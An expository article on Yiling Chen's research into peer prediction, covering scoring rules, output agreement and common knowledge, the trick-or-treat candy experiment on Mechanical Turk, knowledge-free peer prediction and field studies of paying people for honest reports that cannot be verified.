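# Yiling Chen's research on peer prediction: paying for honest answers that cannot be checked

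## Why is it hard to pay for honest answers that nobody can check?

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that score a person's report only by comparing it with other people's reports. Economists and computer scientists developed these rules for situations where there are no correct answers on hand to check reports against, such as when diners rate restaurants, workers on a crowdsourcing site label images, or students grade classmates' essays. Yiling Chen, a computer scientist at Harvard, has studied since the early 2010s which answers such payments elicit and where they fail.

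Answers can be hard to check for different reasons. The quality of a restaurant is partly a matter of taste. How often a product breaks down is a fact, but only its owners know it, as Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) point out in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. They add cases where the outcome arrives too late to be used for rewards, and cases where the report itself determines the outcome. For example, a member of an admissions committee with an effective veto can always make a negative rating agree with the final decision. Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, mention the websites where volunteers help astronomers classify galaxies, and where checking every answer would be too expensive to be practical.

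The simplest arrangement is a flat fee for every answer. It pays the same for honest and dishonest answers, so a participant who cares only about money is indifferent between them. Small motives can then determine what people report. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, observe that ticking "(a)" every time on a multiple-choice questionnaire may be easier than working out the true answer. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, describe a worker on piece rates who earns more per hour by rushing, and a diner who withholds praise because the restaurant might become crowded. Many people will answer carefully anyway, but the fee gives them no financial reason to. Theorists have therefore looked for payments under which honesty earns more than any alternative.

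### Scoring a forecast when the truth comes out

A participant's *signal* is the private information she observes. Her *report* is what she tells the designer, which may differ from her signal. The *common prior* is the probability distribution over signals that all participants share before seeing their own. In an example from Zhang and Chen, a hotel is of high or low quality, and each guest's signal is the good or bad service she experiences. The common prior gives the probability of each quality and the probability of good service at each. A guest who has had bad service uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs about the hotel's quality and about what other guests probably experienced.

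A *mechanism* is a set of rules for what participants may report and what each one earns. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per participant, in which nobody can expect to gain by being the only one to change strategy. It is strict if anyone who does so expects to do worse.

Where the truth eventually appears, the problem has a well-known solution. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability *q* of rain, and let *y* be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The quadratic score pays her 1 − (*q* − *y*)². If she believes that the chance of rain is 0.7 and says so, she earns 0.91 when it rains and 0.51 when it stays dry, which averages to 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Shading the forecast to 0.6 or 0.8 brings the average down to 0.78, and claiming certainty brings it down to 0.70. In general, a forecaster with belief *p* expects

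1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²,

and since her report enters only through the last term, she does best at *q* = *p* and nowhere else. A formula with this property is a *strictly proper scoring rule*. The property is easy to lose. A payment of *q* if it rains and 1 − *q* if it does not looks just as reasonable, yet the same forecaster would maximise it by announcing 100 per cent.

Multiplying a strictly proper rule by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, preserves the incentive to answer honestly, so a designer can increase the gain from doing so or rule out negative payments.

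### Using a peer's report as the outcome

A scoring rule needs an outcome to score against. In the 2005 *Management Science* paper that gave the peer prediction method its name, Miller and colleagues proposed using another person's report as that outcome.

1. Each rater reports her signal to a central body, the centre, and nothing more.
2. The centre takes the report at face value and computes from the common prior how likely each possible signal is for a second person, the reference rater.
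3. The centre scores this forecast, by a strictly proper rule, against what the reference rater reports.

Suppose the reference rater is honest. Then the forecast concerns a real event, and it matches the other rater's own belief about that event only if she reports her true signal. Any other report gives her a forecast she does not believe, which lowers her expected payment under a strictly proper rule. She does not need to do the arithmetic herself if she trusts the centre to do it. The argument requires *stochastic relevance*, meaning that different signals lead a participant to different beliefs about the others' signals. Miller and colleagues prove that in their setting, where products of different types produce different patterns of signals, this condition fails only by numerical coincidence.

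Simply paying people for agreeing can encourage them to lie, as an example from the same paper shows. A product is good or bad with equal chance. A good one pleases a buyer with probability 0.85, and a bad one with probability 0.45. A disappointed buyer still puts the chance that the next buyer was pleased at 0.54, so she will hide her disappointment if the centre pays a fixed sum for a match. Peer prediction instead scores the forecast implied by her report, which is 0.54 if she is honest and 0.71 if she lies. With the quadratic score, she expects about 0.75 for honesty and 0.72 for lying. Miller and colleagues use a logarithmic rule, under which honesty also scores higher, at −0.69 against −0.75.

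These margins are thin, which matters more when trying the product takes effort. A buyer who reports "pleased" without trying the product expects a quadratic score of about 0.769, compared with 0.780 if they try it and report honestly. If the score is paid in dollars, trying the product earns about one extra cent. The paper's remedy is to multiply all payments by a constant large enough to make up for the effort, which keeps honest reporting optimal but makes it more expensive to buy. If trying the product takes ten cents' worth of trouble, the constant here must exceed nine.

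The method also depends heavily on the common prior, which the centre has to know. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating it from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes reply that if people gave those ratings honestly without any special payment, the designer had nothing to fix, and if they did not, the ratings are no guide to the prior. Waggoner and Chen (2013) raise a different concern in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*. Two diners may both think a restaurant is worth four stars, though one is hard to please and the other is especially fond of Chinese food. They will expect different ratings from the next diner, so a centre that computes a single forecast from "four stars" will get at least one of their expectations wrong.

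The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in *Science* in 2004, does not require the designer to know the prior. Each participant gives her own answer and predicts how the whole group will answer. One part of the payment rewards accurate predictions, and the other rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The second part works because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than other people do, so each person sees her true answer as the one the group is most likely to underestimate. The predictions draw on what the MIT Neuroeconomics Laboratory, in *Bayesian Truth Serum*, calls meta-knowledge, or knowledge of what other people know. Participants must still share a prior, and the guarantee holds only in a large group. According to Zhang and Chen, the required size depends on the prior, so a designer who does not know the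 prior cannot be sure that the group is large enough.

### The candy example

A small example shows both the appeal of these payments and their main weakness. It comes from an experiment that Chen ran with three co-authors and reported in *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014). Some children go trick-or-treating at a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B, and they cannot tell which. Each child secretly receives one candy, either an M&M or a gummy bear. The probability of an M&M is 0.2 at a type A house and 0.7 at a type B house. A clown then asks each child which candy she got, and pays her based on her answer and the answer of one other child picked at random.

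| | Peer reports M&M | Peer reports gummy bear |
|---|---|---|
| **Child reports M&M** | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| **Child reports gummy bear** | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The table, which does not look like a scoring rule, belongs to a broader class of payments that Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings described in 2009. This class includes the 2005 method as a special case. Its payments only have to ensure that no child can gain by lying when the others are honest.

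Consider a child who holds an M&M. Across both types of house 45 per cent of children get one, and most of those are at type B, so she puts the chance of a type B house at 0.35 / 0.45, or about 0.78. Her peer then holds an M&M with probability 0.78 × 0.7 + 0.22 × 0.2, which is 0.589 before rounding. If the peer is honest, she expects

- 0.589 × 1.50 + 0.411 × 0.10 ≈ 0.92 for reporting the M&M, and
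- 0.589 × 0.30 + 0.411 × 1.20 ≈ 0.67 for claiming a gummy bear.

A child with a gummy bear thinks there is only a 0.336 chance that her peer has an M&M. She expects to earn about 0.90 if she is honest and 0.57 if she lies. Honesty is therefore each child's best choice if the others are honest, which is what *truthful equilibrium* means, and it earns 0.91 on average over the two candies. Rewarding matches does no harm here, unlike in the case of the disappointed buyer, because whichever candy a child has, her peer is more likely to have the same candy than the other one.

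Now suppose every child says "M&M" whatever she received. Each gets 1.50. A child who says "gummy bear" instead gets 0.30, whichever candy she received, because the others' claims no longer depend on theirs. If everyone says "gummy bear", each gets 1.20 and a lone dissenter gets 0.10, so that is stable too. Both are *uninformative equilibria*, stable situations in which reports do not depend on what participants observed. When everyone says "M&M", the clown pays about 65 per cent more than under honesty and learns nothing about the house.

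Adjusting the numbers in the table can make such outcomes less attractive, but Gao and colleagues note that uninformative equilibria are in general unavoidable when a mechanism compares reports only with one another. Miller and colleagues had already considered collusion and thought it manageable. The centre can choose reference raters at random after the reports are in, and it can balance its budget by charging each rater the amount that some other rater earned. Payments then sum to zero, so the raters as a group cannot take more money out by coordinating. But this answer leaves out effort. With a balanced budget, an honest group and a group that always gives the same report both net zero, but only the honest group has to look at the product first. The uninformative equilibrium remains stable, and the raters are still better off in it.

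Theory alone does not settle which equilibrium people will play. Miller and colleagues, who proposed the 2005 method, expected honesty to be the natural choice, since raters can seldom communicate and many have scruples about lying. Gao and colleagues found little support for that conjecture in earlier work, so they put the clown's offer to paid participants online.

### Chen's part

Yiling Chen is Gordon McKay Professor of Computer Science at Harvard, and her research areas include economics and computation, according to the university's current directory entry (Harvard SEAS, *Yiling Chen*). She is also a faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. According to the center's profile, *Yiling Chen*, her work focuses on the intersection of artificial intelligence and the social sciences, especially how to keep systems reliable when the people who use them behave strategically.

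In 2013, Chen and Bo Waggoner gave the problem its general name, *information elicitation without verification*, which means obtaining information from people when their answers cannot be compared with a known truth. In the setting they describe, participants do not care what the designer does with their answers, unlike bidders in an auction, who care who wins. The designer also never observes the truth, unlike in a prediction market, which eventually pays out on a real event. Most of the usual ways of aligning incentives require either participants who care about the outcome or a designer who eventually observes the truth.

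The main papers fall into two periods. In March 2013 Peter Zhang, an undergraduate whom Chen advised, submitted the thesis *Beyond the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Zhang, 2013), which presents an early version of a mechanism that works without knowledge of the prior. Chen's paper with Waggoner followed in June. It covers the general limits of elicitation and also output agreement, which pays two people more the closer their answers are. Three publications came out in 2014: Zhang and Chen's paper on which information a designer can elicit, the candy experiment, and a shorter paper with Waggoner on output agreement.

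In the second period, Chen turns to mechanisms that use many tasks at once. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) constructs scores that match, on average, those a strictly proper scoring rule would give if the truth were available. The bibliography dblp lists two more papers for 2021, one with Shuran Zheng and Fang-Yi Yu on the limits of multi-task peer prediction, and one with Juntao Wang and Yang Liu that applies peer prediction to combining forecasts.

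## What do people reveal when they are paid to agree?

In the ESP game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish published in 2004, two players see the same image and each type words that describe it. When both have typed the same word, they score points and move on to the next image. The game has collected labels for more than a hundred million images. A player who recognises a woodcock may doubt that her partner knows the species, which makes "bird" the safer word. Waggoner and Chen use this example to ask what information paying for agreement can elicit.

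The ESP game's success puzzled theorists. Peer prediction requires the designer to know the common prior, and other mechanisms restrict what participants may know, but the game produced useful labels without either requirement. Waggoner and Chen studied this puzzle in 2013 and concluded that output agreement brings out *common knowledge*, which is what both players know, both know that both know, and so on without end.

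### Honesty as a matter of degree

Their model starts from a list of possible states of the world, each settling every relevant fact. For an image, one state might be that it shows a dog, that the dog is a dachshund and that there is grass behind it. The players share a prior over the states. A player's knowledge is a *partition* of the states into groups. She learns which group contains the true state but cannot tell the states within that group apart. For someone who does not know what a dachshund looks like, pictures of dachshunds and of other dogs fall into the same group.

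Common knowledge is the finest partition that is coarser than both players' own. It can be built by putting any two states that at least one player cannot tell apart into the same group, until no such pair remains in separate groups. For example, if both players can recognise a dog but only one can recognise a dachshund, it is common knowledge whether the image shows a dog, but not whether the dog is a dachshund.

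The designer's question is a *query*, a rule that assigns a correct answer to any set of beliefs. For example, a city that wants a forecast of next year's snowfall needs one number from a player, not everything she knows about the weather. The query defines how her beliefs determine that number.

Waggoner and Chen also replace the choice between honest and dishonest with a scale they call *specificity*. A player who knows that today is 2 August might answer "August" or "summer", which are less precise than the date but still correct, but she may not answer "January". She must also be consistent, so if she says "summer" on 2 August, she has to say it on every other summer day too. The scale runs from answering from the prior, which ignores what she has observed, to full truthfulness, which uses all of it. An answer based on common knowledge can fall anywhere on the scale, depending on how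 much the players' knowledge overlaps.

### What agreement can and cannot bring out

Output agreement pays people according to how close their answers are, so the designer needs a way to measure the distance between two answers. For a transcription task, this could be the number of edits needed to turn one transcript into the other. Theorem 1 in the 2014 paper shows that answering from common knowledge is a strict equilibrium for any query and any information structure (who can observe what).

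Both players always know which group of the common-knowledge partition contains the true state. If each applies the query to that group and ignores anything else she knows, their answers are identical in every state, so the distance between them is zero and the payment is as high as it can be. If only one player gives a different answer, the distance is above zero and she is certain to earn less.

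This argument relies only on the two answers matching. It would work equally well for two players who had agreed to type "cat" under every picture, so the theorem identifies a good equilibrium without ruling out bad ones. The incentive is also somewhat weaker in the ESP game itself. A player loses nothing by replacing one list of relevant words with another, provided the lists still overlap, but she does lose if she types only irrelevant words.

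Theorem 2 shows that no payment mechanism can guarantee, for every information structure, that players will reveal more than common knowledge. Suppose Ann sees how a coin has landed and Ben sees nothing. Ben's report cannot depend on the coin, so Ann expects the same payment for saying "heads" whether the coin shows heads or tails. If "heads" is her best report when the coin shows heads, it is also a best report when it shows tails. At best, she expects the same payment for honesty as for lying, as she would under a flat fee. Knowing exactly what each player can see would not help the designer in this example.

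Expert knowledge is hard to elicit by paying for agreement, because a partner's report cannot confirm what only the expert can observe, and that may be what the designer wants to learn. Mechanisms that do elicit private signals have to exclude cases like Ann's, for example by requiring stochastic relevance. Her case fails that requirement because Ann learns nothing from the coin about what Ben has seen.

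If every player ignores her signal, the mechanism becomes an ordinary game in which payments depend only on the reports. In Theorem 3, Waggoner and Chen prove that a mechanism has an uninformative equilibrium exactly when this ordinary game has an equilibrium. As in the candy example, nobody gains by being the only one to use her signal. When the number of possible reports is finite, John Nash's theorem guarantees such an equilibrium, although players may have to randomise.

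Designers can still make bad equilibria harder to reach or less profitable. The ESP game pairs players at random, so they have little besides the image to coordinate on. A designer can also check a small share of the answers or plant trusted players who always answer well. Later mechanisms subtract the agreement expected by chance.

### When both players know the answer and say something else

Even when a good equilibrium exists, players have to find it. A player might start from her honest answer, work out her partner's best reply, then her own best reply to that, and so on. In an example from the 2014 paper, this reasoning leads two players to give an answer that both may know is wrong.

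There are three states, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. A hidden shape is a star in state 1 and a triangle in states 2 and 3. Player 1 can tell only whether the state is 1, and player 2 can tell only whether it is 3. Each must name the more likely shape, and they earn 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise.

1. Player 2 starts out honest. In state 3 she says "triangle". Otherwise state 1 has probability 0.40 / 0.75, or 0.53, so she says "star".
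2. Player 1 works out her best reply. In state 1 she says "star". Otherwise she knows that the shape is a triangle, but she puts the chance of state 2 at 0.35 / 0.60, or 0.58. In state 2 her partner says "star", so she does better by saying "star" as well.
3. Player 1 now says "star" whatever she sees, so player 2 does too.

Neither player can gain by changing her answer, although the shape is a triangle with probability 0.60. In state 3 both players are certain that it is a triangle, yet both say "star". Their certainty is not common knowledge, because player 1 cannot rule out that player 2 is in doubt. The common-knowledge partition puts all the states in one group, and the best answer based on that group is "triangle".

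Suppose the designer instead asks for the mean, counting a star as 0 and a triangle as 1, and makes the payment fall with the square of the distance between the answers. Each player's best reply is then the answer she expects from her partner on average. If player 1 starts by answering honestly, the replies change as follows.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1, honest** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
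| **Player 2's best reply** | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 |
| **Player 1's best reply** | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| **Player 2's best reply** | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| **Player 1's best reply** | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

In every state, the answers approach 0.60, the mean according to common knowledge. Each reply averages the previous answers, which keeps their overall mean at 0.60 and narrows the differences between them. Asking which shape is more likely loses this information at every step, because a belief of 0.53 and a belief of 1 both become "star".

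Theorem 4 generalises the good case by showing that, for the mean of any numerical quantity, there is an output agreement mechanism under which this reasoning leads to the common-knowledge answer. By Theorem 5, no such mechanism can guarantee this for the median or the most likely value when there are three or more states. The error can be extreme. With many states and slightly overlapping uncertainties, one improbable star state can start a chain of best replies that ends with both players always saying "star", even if the shape is almost always a triangle.

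A designer who pays for agreement therefore has a reason to ask for an average, such as an estimated number of cells in a microscope image. But these theorems describe how perfectly rational players would reason, and Waggoner and Chen do not claim that people reason this way.

### The candy game with real players

Gao and colleagues tested how people actually behave by having them play the trick-or-treat game. They recruited workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. After an illustrated tutorial and a quiz, 1,988 people played 861 games. Under the four peer prediction treatments, groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds. Players could not talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' past claims. Each player received a dollar plus her average payment per round, and nobody could take part twice.

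| Treatment | Group and rounds | Payment per round | How the games ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 players, 20 rounds | 1.50 if all say "M&M"; 0.91 expected from honesty | About 46% on "M&M"; about 5% honest |
| **2** | 3 players, 20 rounds | 1.50 for any match; 0.98 expected from honesty | 36% on "gummy bear"; under 4% honest |
| **3** | 4 players, 20 rounds | Unanimity is unstable; 0.90 expected from honesty | Under 5% on a fixed three-to-one split; none honest |
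| **4** | 4 players, 30 rounds | 0.15 for unanimity; 0.50 expected from honesty | Under 2% on "M&M"; none honest |
| **5** | 1 player, 20 rounds | 0.90 for any report | Two thirds of players honest throughout |

To classify the games, the researchers had to infer strategies from reports, because a player who receives an M&M and says so may be honest or may say "M&M" every time. They used a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that each player follows one of a few unobserved strategies in each round and sometimes switches between them. A strategy consists of two numbers, the probability of saying "M&M" after receiving an M&M and the probability of saying it after receiving a gummy bear. Perfect honesty is (1, 0), and always saying "M&M" is (1, 1).

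The researchers estimated the strategies and switching rates that made the recorded reports most likely, and used a standard statistical criterion to choose four strategies per treatment. They did not build an honest strategy into the model, but one of the strategies they estimated for treatment 1 was (0.99, 0.04), which is close to honest reporting. They then estimated which strategy each player was using in each round. The model does not account for players switching in response to their partners, but a simpler method based directly on the reports gave almost the same results for the equilibria in which players do not randomise.

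In treatment 1, the share of games at the "M&M" equilibrium rose from 8 per cent to about 46 per cent. A third of the players said "M&M" throughout, and another third switched to it partway through.

Treatment 2 paid the same for agreeing on either answer, so neither was the obvious one to coordinate on. More players began honestly, 32 per cent against 16 per cent in treatment 1, but many groups then settled on everyone answering "gummy bear". Gummy bears were only slightly more common, at 55 per cent of the candies, but players said in the exit survey that they had noticed this and used it to coordinate.

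Treatments 3 and 4 paid each player according to the reports of all three partners. In treatment 3, a player could gain by breaking a unanimous vote, so unanimity was no longer an equilibrium. More than half of the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin. The more complicated payment table may have confused them, or they may have been playing an equilibrium in which everyone randomises. In treatment 4, unanimity paid less than a third of what honesty would have paid, and groups avoided it. They still averaged 0.57 per round, more than the 0.50 expected if everyone had been honest.

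Neither of these two treatments had any honest games, but this makes honesty look rarer than it was, because a game counted as honest only if all four players were. Individually, 20 per cent of players in treatment 3 and 16 per cent in treatment 4 were honest throughout. If honesty were independent across players, a rate of 20 per cent would produce an all-honest group of four only once in 625 games. It is fairer to compare the individual rates, which are still far below the two thirds of players who were honest throughout under constant pay.

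### Why the candy game may not settle the matter

Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than strategic behaviour. In their game, an honest player only had to repeat what she saw on the screen. With a flat fee she had no reason to consider doing anything else, but a payment table gave her a reason to look for a more profitable strategy. The result is weak evidence about tasks where an honest answer requires work, which are the tasks where a flat fee is most likely to fail.

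Players also met the same partners round after round and could see what those partners had claimed. This made coordination easier to learn and allows equilibria that a single round would not have. For future work, the researchers proposed reshuffling the groups after each round. People on constant pay played alone, so any difference in honesty between them and the other players could also reflect playing alone rather than the payment.

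The constant-pay players also had nothing to gain from lying, whereas people who report on their neighbours often have something to gain. In *Paying for the Truth* (2016), Roth and Rigol asked farmers in India for reports about their neighbours that would help determine cash prizes. Without payment for accuracy, the farmers lied in favour of family and friends. Peer prediction payments improved the reports about as much as payments based on later verification.

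In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2020), 1,345 small-business owners in Amravati, India, ranked one another on profits, income and assets. The rankings were about a third less accurate when they could influence who received a 100-dollar grant. With a grant at stake, peer prediction payments more than doubled the accuracy of private reports about others, although the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size. The payments did not make people's reports about themselves more accurate.

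These field results conflict with the candy experiment less than they seem to. The surveyors in Amravati told people that honest answers were likely to earn more, but did not explain the payment formula. Lehmann (2024) calls this the "intimidation method" in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 mechanisms. This method tests whether people believe a promise, whereas the candy players could see the payments and look for ways to exploit them.

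Telling people that honesty will maximise their pay often makes them more honest. In one experiment that Lehmann describes, people said they would donate 77 per cent of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, but gave 44 per cent when the money was real. Those told that honesty would maximise their pay said 47 per cent. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, participants reported coin flips and dice rolls and earned extra for heads and high numbers. The same kind of assurance made them exaggerate less, and showing them their scores added little.

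Surveys on sensitive subjects have given less consistent results. Gao and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which more psychologists admitted to questionable research practices under the Bayesian truth serum than in a control group. *Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025) found the opposite pattern. Its 877 participants were less willing to agree with socially undesirable statements under the truth serum than under an ordinary incentive, and an interim payment meant to build trust did not significantly help. *Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022) also found weak evidence that predicting other people's answers changes a person's own, which makes it harder to attribute a shift to the payment.

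Lehmann judges the evidence for these mechanisms limited and generally weak. In a 2022 experiment, one of the more informative in the review, Aurélien Baillon and two co-authors made participants work for information and explained the payments in full, without hinting that honesty was best. Participants judged which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the true one, and could draw a marble from the true box only after completing an unpaid chore. Those whose pay depended on a bet about other people's answers did the chore more often than those paid a flat fee, but less often than those paid for naming the correct box.

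## When can private information be elicited, and must the designer know what people believe?

No payment could give Ann a reason to report her coin honestly, because what she saw gave her no information about what Ben had seen. In 2014, Zhang and Chen worked out which private signals this obstacle makes impossible to elicit. They also asked whether a designer who does not know the common prior can still elicit the others.

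### Signals that no payment can tell apart

Suppose the M&Ms in the candy example come in red and blue, and each child's colour is random at both types of house. A child with a red M&M then has the same beliefs about the other children's candies as a child with a blue one, so Theorem 1 in the 2014 paper implies that no mechanism can make her strictly prefer to report her true colour, even if the designer knows the prior.

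The reasoning is the same as for Ann. A child with either colour has the same beliefs about what the other children will report, so any answer that is best with one colour is also best with the other.

Stochastic relevance rules out such cases. In Zhang and Chen's version, each signal a person might receive must lead her to a different belief about the combination of everyone else's signals. Miller and colleagues had required more: each signal had to lead to a different belief about any single other person's signal. For example, suppose two people each toss a fair coin and a third learns only whether the coins match. Whatever she learns, she still thinks each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. But if the coins match, she knows they show either two heads or two tails, so her signal changes her beliefs about the pair.

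The theorem covers *signal-specific* queries, in which two different signals never share an honest way of answering. Asking for a candy's kind and colour is signal-specific, but asking only for its kind is not, because a child with a red M&M and a child with a blue one would both honestly answer "M&M". The payment table from the candy experiment would still elicit that answer.

Zhang and Chen expect most real situations to satisfy stochastic relevance. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) still calls it the weakest assumption a designer can hope for.

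A designer who knows the prior and asks people for their signals can reach this limit with *generalized peer prediction*. It works like the 2005 method, except that the designer uses each person's report to forecast all the other reports together. The two methods are identical for two people, but with three people, generalized peer prediction can also elicit whether the coins match. The 2005 method cannot do this because it forecasts only one reference rater's report at a time.

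### Letting a neighbour make the forecast

Generalized peer prediction uses the prior only to turn a report into a forecast. The participants know the prior, so one of them can make the forecast instead. Zhang built *knowledge-free peer prediction* on this idea in his thesis, and the 2014 paper extended it to people whose signals follow different patterns. The mechanism needs at least three people.

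1. The designer arranges the participants in a circle in random order.
2. In round 1, everyone reports a signal.
3. In round 2, each person sees the report of the neighbour before her. She then forecasts the reports of everyone except herself and that neighbour.
4. Each person earns a *prediction score* for the accuracy of her own forecast, and an *information score* for the accuracy of the next person's forecast, which that person made after seeing her report.

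The prediction score rewards people for forecasting honestly, and the information score rewards them for reporting their true signal, since a false one misleads the next person. The two incentives do not interfere, because each person's forecast and signal report are scored separately and neither report affects the score for the other. The designer only has to apply a scoring rule to the reports.

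Suppose Dana, Eli and Finn each receive a candy at the same house. Eli sees Dana's report and forecasts Finn's. If everyone is honest, Eli should put the chance that Finn holds an M&M at

- 0.66 if he and Dana both have M&Ms,
- 0.48 if they have one of each, and
- 0.26 if they both have gummy bears.

Now suppose Dana has an M&M and claims a gummy bear. If Eli has an M&M, his forecast falls from 0.66 to 0.48, and if he has a gummy bear, it falls from 0.48 to 0.26. Dana thinks there is a 0.589 chance that Eli has an M&M. Under the quadratic score, the expected loss from a wrong forecast is the square of the error, so lying costs her

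0.589 × (0.662 − 0.484)² + 0.411 × (0.484 − 0.262)² ≈ 0.039.

If Dana has a gummy bear, the same calculation with a 0.336 chance of an M&M gives a loss of 0.043 from lying. A designer who knew the prior could use the 2005 method to raise that loss to 0.064, because the forecast would then move from 0.589 to 0.336. Eli has already learned something about the house from his own candy, so Dana's report moves his forecast less. Not knowing the prior therefore weakens the incentive by about a third in this example.

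### When the neighbour ignores a lie

The mechanism works only if a false report would change a neighbour's forecast, a requirement called *second-order stochastic relevance*. For any true signal and any false one that a person might report instead, at least one other person, holding some possible signal, must forecast the rest differently after hearing the false report than after hearing the true one. The order of the circle is random, so anyone who reports must allow for the possibility that this other person will receive her report.

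A neighbour may also hear a report that her own signal shows to be impossible. In the equilibrium Zhang and Chen analyse, she ignores it and forecasts from her own signal alone. Lying can then carry no penalty. Suppose three people always see the same thing, either all M&Ms or all gummy bears. Stochastic relevance holds, because each signal reveals exactly what the others have. But if Dana has an M&M and claims a gummy bear, Eli knows this is impossible and still forecasts an M&M for Finn, so Dana's score doesn't fall. Output agreement would work here, since what everyone sees is common knowledge.

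The two conditions differ only when some combinations of signals are impossible. Suppose every combination is possible and two of Dana's signals, *a* and *b*, always lead her neighbour to the same forecast. Take any pair of signals for Eli and Finn, and divide its probability given *a* by its probability given *b*. This ratio can depend only on Eli's signal, because Eli's forecast of Finn is the same after *a* and *b*. By the same argument with Eli and Finn swapped, it can depend only on Finn's signal. The ratio is therefore constant, and it must equal one because both sets of probabilities add up to one. Then *a* and *b* lead Dana to the same beliefs about Eli and Finn, which violates ordinary stochastic relevance too.

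### Smaller groups and more signals

The Bayesian truth serum had already removed the need for the designer to know the prior, but it can fail in small groups. In a three-person example from Witkowski and Parkes (2014), *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, one person expects a score of −0.45 if she is honest and 0.30 if she misreports her signal. Their mechanism, first presented in 2012, takes another participant's forecast of how common the "high" signal is. It raises this forecast if a person reports "high" and lowers it if she reports "low", then scores the result against a third person's report. Under this mechanism, the person in the example expects an information score of 0.79 if she is honest and 0.66 if she misreports.

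This works for three or more people, but only with two possible signals. An example in Zhang's thesis, recast as hotel ratings, shows how it fails with three signals.

| | Poor | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad hotel** | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Fine hotel** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The two types of hotel are equally likely. A guest who has a good stay becomes fairly sure that the hotel is the fine type, where excellent stays are even more common than good ones. Her estimate of the chance that another guest had a good stay rises from 0.25 to 0.34, and her estimate for an excellent stay rises from 0.30 to 0.42. If her report pushes someone else's forecast towards the rating she names, she does better by saying her stay was excellent.

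Radanovic and Faltings (2013) extended the method to more than two signals in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*. According to Zhang and Chen, their version requires that a person is most likely to receive a given signal when another person has received the same one. The hotel example also violates this condition, because a guest is more likely to have a good stay when another guest's stay was excellent (0.35) than when it was good (0.34).

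Knowledge-free peer prediction works in the hotel example because every combination of ratings is possible and each rating leads to different beliefs. But the incentive to be honest is very small. A guest who exaggerates "good" to "excellent" loses only about 0.0005 in expected quadratic score, roughly 1/150 of what the M&M holder loses by lying, measured the same way. A strict equilibrium guarantees that lying lowers the expected score, but the loss may be too small for anyone to notice.

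| Mechanism | People | Possible signals | Designer needs the prior? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Generalized peer prediction** | 2 or more | Any finite number | Yes | Stochastic relevance |
| **Bayesian truth serum** | A large group | Any finite number | No | Same odds for everyone, given the state |
| **Robust truth serum** | 3 or more | 2 | No | Same odds for everyone, given the state |
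| **Its 2013 extension** | 3 or more | Any finite number | No | As above, and each signal best predicts itself |
| **Knowledge-free peer prediction** | 3 or more | Any finite number | No | Second-order stochastic relevance |

### What participants have to do

Knowledge-free peer prediction shifts the hard work from the designer to the participants. In the 2014 version, each person forecasts the combination of all the remaining reports. With ten guests and five possible ratings, eight reports remain, with 390,625 possible combinations. Groups of three avoid this problem because each person forecasts only one report.

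Everyone must also report a signal before anyone can forecast, which is awkward when participants arrive at different times. Zhang suggests starting a new round whenever three people have arrived. Alternatively, each person can state in advance what she would forecast after every report she might hear. She can then leave at once, but with five possible ratings she has to give 25 probabilities instead of five.

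Zhang also considered the case where the designer does not know people's effort costs. If these costs have no upper limit, no mechanism can make everyone willing to take part and also obtain honest signals from them all. His remedy is to auction the places. The person who asks for the most drops out, and the others receive that amount on top of their scores.

He did not expect people to do explicit Bayesian calculations, and called for experiments to test whether they would be honest anyway. Lehmann considers complexity the main reason that evidence on such mechanisms is weak, since payments cannot guide people who do not understand how their reports affect what they are paid.

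The mechanism also has the same weakness as the candy game. If Dana, Eli and Finn always say "M&M" and forecast "M&M" with certainty, each earns the maximum of 2, rather than the roughly 1.56 they would earn by being honest.

### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, tried to make honesty pay more than such equilibria without using the prior. They first proved that honesty cannot always pay strictly more than every alternative. Suppose all the children call M&Ms gummy bears and gummy bears M&Ms. Their reports then look exactly like honest reports from a second town where the probabilities of the two candies are swapped. If honesty always paid more than swapping the labels, honest children in each town would earn more than honest children in the other, which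 is impossible.

Their *Disagreement Mechanism* therefore aims to make honesty pay more than everything except relabelling. Each person reports a signal and a forecast at the same time. She earns a score for her forecast and pays a penalty if a randomly chosen peer reports the same signal but a different forecast. With a common prior, honest people with the same signal make the same forecast. If an M&M holder claims a gummy bear but forecasts 0.589, which she believes, she risks the penalty because real gummy-bear holders forecast 0.336. If she copies their forecast, she lowers her prediction score. Radanovic and Faltings had independently published this part in 2014.

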